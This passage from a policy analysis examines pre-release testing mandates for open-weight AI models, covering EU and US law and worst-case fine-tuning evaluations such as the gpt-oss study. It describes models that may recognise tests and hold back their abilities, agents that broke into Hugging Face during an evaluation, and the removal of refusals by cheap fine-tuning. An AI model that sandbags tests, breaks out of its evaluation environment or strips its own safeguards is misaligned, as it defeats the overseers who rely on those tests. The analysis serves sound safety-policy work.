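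Limiting a rule to either closed or open models leaves gaps. A rule that covers only closed models could apply to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 but would not cover version 1.2 if Meta publishes the weights as planned. A rule that covers only open releases would have required testing of Kimi K3.1 Pro before its developer uploaded the weights, but not before the hosted service opened. It would also not cover a closed model whose weights later leaked.

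### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source providers from only two of the four duties that Article 53 places on providers of general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks). A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, together with information on the model's architecture and use, does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, including the results of its evaluations, or give information to companies that build products on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

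None of the four duties requires a provider to test for dangerous capabilities. Providers of ordinary closed models don't have to run such tests either, so the exemption only reduces paperwork for developers of open-weight models.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, an open-weight model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. GLM-5.3's MIT licence has no such condition.

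#### Losing the exemption

The exemption ends and the testing duty begins when a model counts as posing "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model does so if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because this definition would be hard to apply by itself, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence.

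The Commission can also put a model in this class when its compute is below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of users. This makes the European rule more flexible than a pure compute threshold, and in principle the Commission could use it for an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. But officials have to decide to designate the model, and they may not learn enough about it until its weights are public.

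Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, say that evaluation should take place particularly before the model first goes on the market. Providers of open and closed models have the same duties, but some of these duties fit open models badly. Protecting the weights from theft, for example, makes little sense once anyone can download them.

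A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lets providers show that they comply. Its signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Özcan and colleagues point out that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. The French company Mistral, known for its open models, reportedly committed to the Code, but Meta refused to sign.

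EU law requires providers to test models above the threshold, but the providers run the tests themselves and decide whether the results are good enough. They do not need the Commission's approval before publishing the weights.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

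The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could shut down a closed model's service in Europe, but it would remove only the official copy of an open model. The Commission can therefore best influence an open release before the upload, when the prospect of a fine may persuade the provider to test properly, though a fine is less of a threat to a developer with no business in Europe.

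### The American framework

No US federal law requires anyone to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine certain advanced models before public release. The administration finished the framework by the order's 1 August deadline. But as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

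The order and the deadline are public, but the framework's coverage is known only from unnamed people who described it to reporters, mostly after officials met technology companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* cites several sources briefed on the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who gave a similar account of the exemption for open models.

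The Wall Street Journal's account, also from people familiar with the matter, differs slightly. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes a framework that covers only closed American models and exempts open models made by American companies. On that reading, Kimi and GLM fall outside the framework both because they are open and because they are foreign. In all three accounts, a developer can publish weights without a review. The accounts may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be, but no outlet has reported the opposite.

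#### How the review works

The framework reportedly gives the government up to 30 days to review a covered model before release. During that time the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to send models as close as possible to the final release.

An open model could go through the same procedure. Its developer can withhold the weights for 30 days as easily as a closed developer can, as Z.ai did for a shorter time with GLM-5.3. Testing a nearly finished version would suit an open release particularly well. The exemption looks more like a decision about competition than about feasibility. In the week before the meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries, and Nvidia had just organised the industry's letter against restrictions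 on open weights. The timing suggests that Huang may have changed the policy, but doesn't prove it.

The review is formally voluntary, but executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. OpenAI delayed its newest models while the administration completed the framework. This pressure falls on the closed developers that the framework covers. The framework reportedly allows open developers to publish without asking.

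#### The reported plan to add open models

At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative news site the Daily Signal that also relies on anonymous sources. This is consistent with the Axios report that the framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models "once they've been released", which leaves room for a review before release.

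Ending the exemption might bring few open models under the framework, because models must also have state-of-the-art capability to be covered. The Journal's sources thought this requirement would bring in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. If Meta's closed models aren't advanced enough, an open model of similar ability wouldn't be either. To cover many open releases, officials would also have to lower the capability threshold or set it at a particular level of hacking ability.

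No public document shows whether officials acted on the idea of adding open models, because the framework has stayed secret. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it, as Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, so the companies most affected by an extension to open models had seen less of the rules than their closed competitors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the administration still had not released the framework. In early November The Information reported that officials were refusing to share information about it.

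The secrecy is a practical problem for anyone who wants to publish weights, because they can't plan for a threshold they haven't seen. Officials may have good reasons to keep the hacking benchmark classified, since a developer that knew the questions could train for them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that the benchmark might need to be secret but the workings of the programme did not.

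### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, lists no exemption for open weights in any of them. California's definition of "deploy" clearly includes open releases, since it covers making a model available to others for "modification" and "copying" as well as for use.

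A developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks.

Meta would have had no duties under these laws for Llama 3.1. If Ergo's training exceeded the threshold, Amazon would have the full set of duties. A company of Z.ai's size would have only the basic duties, even for a model with more dangerous capabilities.

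These are duties to disclose. The safety framework comes closest to a duty to test, because a company that has promised to run certain tests breaks the law if it skips them. But the company chooses the tests and the pass mark. It can also publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights, so that readers learn about a problem only when anyone can already download the model.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further than California's SB 53 by barring large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The resulting RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

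Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit is better than trusting a company's own account, but a yearly one may come months after a release. If the auditor then finds that the company's biological tests were inadequate, the company can improve them for its next open model, but it will be too late for the one it has already published.

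### Bills in Congress

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers open weights in the most detail of the federal proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, but the details here come from the July text.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into tiers. An earlier draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The July text drops that condition for the lowest tier, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue would still have to report on its models. "Large" developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, for which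 the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a further assessment from a licensed verification organisation.

Like California's law, the House text defines "deploy" to include offering a model for modification and copying. It also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, began as a hosted service. If the model were over the compute threshold, Moonshot would have to assess the risks again before releasing the weights, rather than rely on the assessment it had made when it could still monitor users. It would also have to publish a new disclosure.

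The definition of catastrophic risk is less helpful because two of its provisions seem to conflict. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it excludes information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore excuse an answer that is in a textbook but not one that only a competitor's model gives. Yet the definition counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and an open model that anyone can download arguably makes its help publicly available. Under that provision, developers might be able to use one another's releases as an excuse. A final law should make clear whether they can.

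The July text requires large developers to assess their models' capabilities and use the results to decide whether to deploy them. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but developers would choose their own risk thresholds and decide for themselves whether to deploy. As introduced, the bill also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would be useful for an open model mainly if officials learned of the danger before the developer uploaded the weights.

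#### Proposals that could block a release

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts the bill with earlier voluntary commitments. The bill has the clearest testing requirement of these proposals, but a compute threshold could exempt an efficient open model like DeepSeek-V3.

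Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Open-weight developers would need approval before uploading the weights, and might find it harder to get than closed developers that can promise to monitor their users.

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House, want mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention open weights. In it, Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, argues that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their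 systems are widely used, and that outsiders should check the work. According to Transformer, the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see an American open model before release, but they could not work inside the Chinese company Moonshot unless it agreed.

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a separate bill. Its terms are known only from a Reuters report, summarised in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. If the senators define those capabilities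 by comparison with the best closed models, the bill will leave out most open ones, for the same reason that a "state of the art" test does.

The table sets out what each law or proposal would require of an open-weight model. "Reported" marks terms that come from unnamed people.

| Law or proposal | Models covered | Treatment of open weights | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Same duties as closed models | Test: the provider evaluates its own model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
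| White House framework | Closed, state-of-the-art models (reported) | Exempt (reported) | None for open models; voluntary government testing for closed ones | Finished in August 2026, unpublished |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | No exemption | Disclose | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | No exemption listed | Disclose | From January 2027 |
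| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | No exemption listed | Disclose, with yearly audits of large developers from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Releasing weights can require a new risk assessment | Disclose, with yearly audits of large developers | Bill, since revised |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Above a compute threshold | Testing would precede release | Test: the government evaluates the model | Bill |
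| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval would precede release | Obtain approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Not mentioned in the announcement | Follow a safety framework, with outside checks | Outline |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Most advanced capabilities (reported) | Not reported | Prevent catastrophic risks; the government could block a release (reported) | Unpublished |

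A legislature could combine several of these criteria. Developers can estimate compute before training, so a compute threshold would give them early warning that a test may be required. A fixed capability threshold could then cover efficient models that use less compute, and it would still apply when open developers reached a level that closed developers had passed months before. The European Act comes closest to this combination. It presumes that models above a compute threshold have high-impact capabilities and lets regulators designate others, but its definition of those capabilities still changes as the most advanced models improve. A developer's revenue could determine how much paperwork it must file and who pays for the tests. The law would still need separate rules for people who modify a released model, and some relief for universities and volunteers who publish a capable one.

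## Testing what a modified model can do

An obvious objection to testing open-weight models is that it is pointless, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for giving different users different levels of access, explains that evaluators test one set of weights, but a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing can then remove the model's trained refusals. People can therefore turn a model that passed into any number of versions that would have failed, and nobody tests those versions before they are used.

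The facts behind the objection are sound. Researchers who studied Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 fine-tuned it with less than $500 of computing, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2's refusals withstand manipulative prompts, but it warns that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well those safeguards do on such tests.

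Some models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. Those refusals don't show that Opus is bad at hacking, because testing a model that refuses measures only what it will do, which may be far less than what it can do.

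### Testing the weights instead of the refusals

The objection defeats a test of refusals. It doesn't defeat a test of capability, provided that the evaluators modify the model themselves before they measure it. Let *b* be a budget of money, skill and time, and define

C(b) = the highest score on a dangerous task that any modification within budget b can produce

Testing the model as released gives roughly C(0). No modified version scores above C(b) if its makers have at most *b* to spend. If C(b) is below the level a regulator considers dangerous, removing the model's refusals within that budget does not make it dangerous, and nobody has to test each version separately.

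Nobody can try every modification, so the best score that evaluators reach is only a lower bound on C(b). The main uncertainty in this kind of test is how far the true value might exceed that score.

A mandate that took this approach would have to give evaluators the weights, or some other means of fine-tuning the model, and enough time to do it before release. It would also have to specify the kind of attacker whose budget they should match. It should ask for scores both before and after the modification. If a score jumps from nearly zero to expert level, the shipped model's apparent safety came from its refusals, and the regulator needs to know how hard those are to remove.

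Tests of the model as shipped would still be useful. AISI notes that although anyone can trivially disable the filters that come with an open-weight model, these filters guard against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and companies can build them into products.

### How a worst-case fine-tuning test works

OpenAI ran the first major test of this kind before it released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tested a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

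Evaluators begin by choosing an adversary. OpenAI imagined one with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. A rough calculation shows the difference. Assume that a rented AI chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $1 million buys 400,000 hours, and

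400,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about 2% of 2.5 × 10²⁵, the lower of the two hypothetical figures given earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The adversary has enough compute for a great deal of extra training but has to start from somebody else's model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists six attributes of an adversary that evaluators should fix in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, finances and time. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to a plan of analysis beforehand. Fixing the adversary in advance makes sense because a developer that chose it after seeing the results could pick one too weak to make its model fail.

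The evaluators next train the model further to remove its refusals, while trying to preserve its other abilities. OpenAI reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Then they train the model for the dangerous domain. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, the model practised answering specialist questions, doing research on the web and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, it practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

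Evaluators also give the model tools, because an adversary would. OpenAI supplied a web browser in both domains and, for hacking, a command line with standard security software. A browser can distort the results, because the model could look up published solutions to many of these challenges. OpenAI blocked the sites that hosted them and saw no cheating.

After training, the evaluators test the model on tasks they kept out of the training data. They compare its scores with those of human experts to gauge whether its help would be useful, and with those of other models to gauge marginal risk.

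### The biology results

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged that its closed model o3 was below High, so it used a version of o3 without refusals as the main comparison. It also tested three rival open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

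| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; level with all three open rivals |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on practical know-how for the same stages | 80% | One point above o3; level with Kimi K2 |
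| TroubleshootingBench | The cause of a failed experiment, using unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below the experts and o3; above the open rivals |

The Gryphon result shows most clearly why evaluators have to remove a model's refusals before testing it. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, but after the training it scored higher than the experts.

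The two tests of laboratory troubleshooting were more reassuring, since gpt-oss did not match the experts even after targeted training. But OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss falls short of the High threshold depends heavily on this one kind of task. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA is a poor measure of what an attacker needs, both o3 and gpt-oss may have been closer to High than OpenAI thought.

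SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, served as an outside evaluator and ran four more automated tests with OpenAI, covering knowledge of human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and advanced biology. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It scored slightly closer to o3 on these tests than on OpenAI's own. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared too late for SecureBio to include them.

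Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing it. OpenAI considered the findings when deciding to publish the weights.

### The hacking results

The hacking training achieved very little. The score rose slightly on professional-level challenges that OpenAI had kept out of the training, but the gain was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. OpenAI also built five simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model completed an attack on any of them without hints.

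Wallace and colleagues offer several explanations. The original gpt-oss had never refused these hacking tasks, so removing its refusals added nothing. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, and a little more training on hacking did not improve them. None of the other methods the team tried for drawing out the model's ability added more than four percentage points.

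Persistence might work where training didn't. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 11% in 12 attempts, the number used for OpenAI's reported cyber scores, and 97% in 367. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws can tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably can't. The right number of attempts therefore depends on the adversary, and a mandate should specify it along with the budget.

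OpenAI's hacking results were out of date a year later. Axios reported that Z.ai had let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments before it beat Fable 5 on CyberGym. The score doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from that practice, but it makes assuming that specialist training adds little risky. OpenAI had found that such training added little, but its model lacked the general skills to benefit.

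Kimi K3 had some of those skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the news site Forkast. American frontier models reached step 28.5 on average. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the joint American and British tests, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, in 41 tasks based on software vulnerabilities. With their safeguards off, the best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

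### How far to trust the gpt-oss study

METR checked OpenAI's method but did not repeat the tests, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. Some of these improved the test. For example, OpenAI added practice at finding errors in protocols and reran ProtocolQA after correcting a version that had overestimated performance.

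METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six most urgent recommendations. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's statement before publication. METR says the approval process did not alter its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an unpublished draft because OpenAI asked it to.

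A review like this is much better than none, but outsiders still can't tell how close gpt-oss came to failing. A mandate could fix this fairly easily by having the regulator set the threshold, or at least see it before the test begins.

The comparison with open rivals has a different weakness. OpenAI gave the malicious training to gpt-oss but not to DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so it underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. This probably made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was, which is the safer error, but it also meant that nobody knew how dangerous the rivals already were. A small marginal risk is not very reassuring if the existing models are dangerous enough. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could bring open models to the High level without any one of them making a clear jump.

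They acknowledge other gaps. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and some scores had margins of error of several points. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would find difficult.

A fixed level of ability is a better standard for passing the test than the leading closed model of the day, just as it is for deciding which models a mandate covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. A finding that an open model is weaker than Astra would therefore not be reassuring, whereas a finding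 that it is weaker than o3 still would be, because o3 was below High.

### How rare these tests are

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published in May by the research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and don't account for risks distinctive to open ones. It proposes four practices, which it calls "proportional evaluation", and reviews the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four practices, and most met none.

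In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models didn't mention any tests of modified models. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The two papers reach similar conclusions, but they are not entirely independent because Stephen Casper worked on both. Casper and colleagues also worry about incentives, because without a common test of modified models, a developer can do well in evaluations with superficial safeguards.

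Outside researchers have since tested modified versions of several open models, but usually after release. Examples include the fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5 and Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 without its safety training. These studies are useful to defenders but come too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

In October 2026 AISI tested open-weight protein models, which are small specialised systems for biological research. Developers have sometimes justified publishing the weights of such models on the grounds that they filtered dangerous material from the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that the filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects might not last once someone fine-tuned the model. A regulator who tested only the released version would have seen that the filtering worked, but not that fine-tuning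 might weaken it.

### Why a pass is an estimate and not a ceiling

A model passes a worst-case test when one team fails to make it dangerous with the budget and methods it has at the time. Someone else may succeed later, because the weights remain available after release.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should test versions trained for particular tasks, and that only OpenAI has committed to this, with limited evidence that it follows through. A commenter objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people go on fine-tuning it and building better scaffolds, the software that helps a model plan its work and use tools. Another commenter largely concedes this but replies that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't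 test those either. Testing those versions seems a reasonable minimum, though it won't show what a model can do with scaffolds built later.

Training methods are also improving, and using them takes less skill. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can fine-tune four language models by itself to raise their scores on seven benchmarks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 34.1%. Both scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but an open-weight model was already as good at this work as a leading closed one in mid-2026. An adversary who has never trained a model may soon be able to download an assistant that can help do it, and evaluators will have to revise their assumptions about which adversaries can make which modifications.

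Someone with more money than the evaluators assumed may also modify the model, possibly without intending harm. METR points out that OpenAI's study left out actors with larger budgets, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Other people could then develop those weights further, with a better starting point than gpt-oss.

People can also use one model to modify another. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes how open models can gain harmful scientific capabilities when fine-tuned on apparently harmless answers from a more capable closed model. A test of the open model alone would miss this, and its result could become outdated whenever someone released a better closed model.

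Casper and colleagues note that merging models, compressing them or modifying them in several other ways can also weaken their safety, but that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning. Even a single method has many settings, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Testing every combination of methods and settings would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones a thorough test can leave out.

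#### Models that recognise tests

A model might also do worse on a test because it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examines 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers looked for patterns in each model's internal activity that distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. They report that their accuracy in telling the two apart increased predictably with model size.

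The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers left the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, out of their main analysis because of anomalous patterns. More importantly, they showed that the information is present inside the models, not that the models use it to hide what they can do. Worst-case training should still provide some protection, because it rewards success at the dangerous task and so pushes a model that is holding back to stop. The model might still hold back on tasks that the evaluators didn't think to include.

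#### What a pass can establish

Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and warned that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible".

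Krueger's point is logically right, but a test that can only find danger is still worth running if it finds danger often enough. As in the earlier worked example, even a test that misses half of all hazards can be worth its cost. But a regulator would be wrong to certify a model as safe. A more accurate certificate would state which adversary the evaluators imitated, what they spent, which tools and modifications they tried, and when they ran the tests.

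### What the tests cost and who can run them

To faithfully imitate an adversary with a seven-figure computing budget, evaluators may have to spend a similar amount, and they also need specialists in biology or security to build the tasks. Amazon could easily afford this for Ergo, but a start-up might not be able to.

European law already requires regulators to keep such burdens proportionate to their purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to apply that principle to the AI Act's testing duties. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary from the security company that Lahav runs, describes a three-step check that weighs a test against the computing and staff effort it requires and the disruption it causes to a release. A test must be suitable for its purpose before these burdens are considered.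 A refusal test of an open-weight model would be unlikely to meet that condition if its purpose were to assess the risk from determined attackers.

In the gpt-oss tests, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and adding a browser, which are cheaper than training it for a dangerous domain. A regulator could save money by requiring those two steps for every covered model, and the full training only for models whose first scores passed a set threshold. This carries some risk because specialist training may improve some models much more than it improved gpt-oss, so the regulator would need to set the threshold well below the danger level.

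The developer is in the best position to run the test, since it knows the model and already has the equipment to train it. OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods on gpt-oss, and an outside laboratory with weaker methods would probably have produced a lower score, which would have made the model look safer. But a developer that wants to publish has little reason to try hard to make its own model fail. It seems best to divide the work, with the developer doing the training and outsiders approving the plan, inspecting the training runs and measuring the results.

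SecureBio's recent work for OpenAI shows that outside testers can do their share of pre-release testing quickly. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the closed model GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, including an unreleased variant without biological safeguards. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The variants differed only in their safeguards, so a test that included weeks of dangerous training would take longer.

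SecureBio's most important finding was that an early variant of Astra, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Even without the update, the filters would have stood between Astra's users and the model. The finding would have mattered more for an open-weight model, because anyone running one can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the improved refusals.

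### The danger of making the modified model

A worst-case test creates the kind of model that the mandate is meant to keep from being released. OpenAI did not release the weights of its modified gpt-oss models and described their training only in general terms. It judged that the value of being open about the method outweighed the help the description might give attackers.

Theft of a modified model would be worse than an early leak of the original, because the thief would have the dangerous version without paying to train it. Developers of open-weight models may not be ready to prevent such theft, since they have little reason to build expensive protection around files they plan to give away in a few weeks. A mandate would therefore have to set security standards for the modified weights, the specialist training data and the machines that hold them, and require evaluators to delete what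 they no longer need.

A model can also do damage while the test is running. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the worst-case version of a hacking model would have fewer safeguards and more training in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the month after the break-in, sets out plans to secure the company's research environments and expand monitoring of its models' reasoning. Smaller developers and private testers would need comparable precautions, which would add to the cost.

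Evaluators can reduce the danger by using harmless substitute tasks, as OpenAI did when it had gpt-oss look for mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. A model trained on such tasks is less hazardous than one trained on real attack plans. But the less the tasks resemble what an attacker would do, the less certain evaluators can be that a low score means low risk.

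## Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

A worst-case fine-tuning test would be less of an obstacle to open releases if developers could build safeguards that fine-tuning doesn't easily remove. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much modification it withstands before failing. Researchers have tried to increase it by training finished models to resist modification, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and by confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete before release. The evidence is strongest for filtering, but it comes from fairly small models, and filtering is usually inexpensive to reverse.

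### Why the knowledge outlasts the refusal

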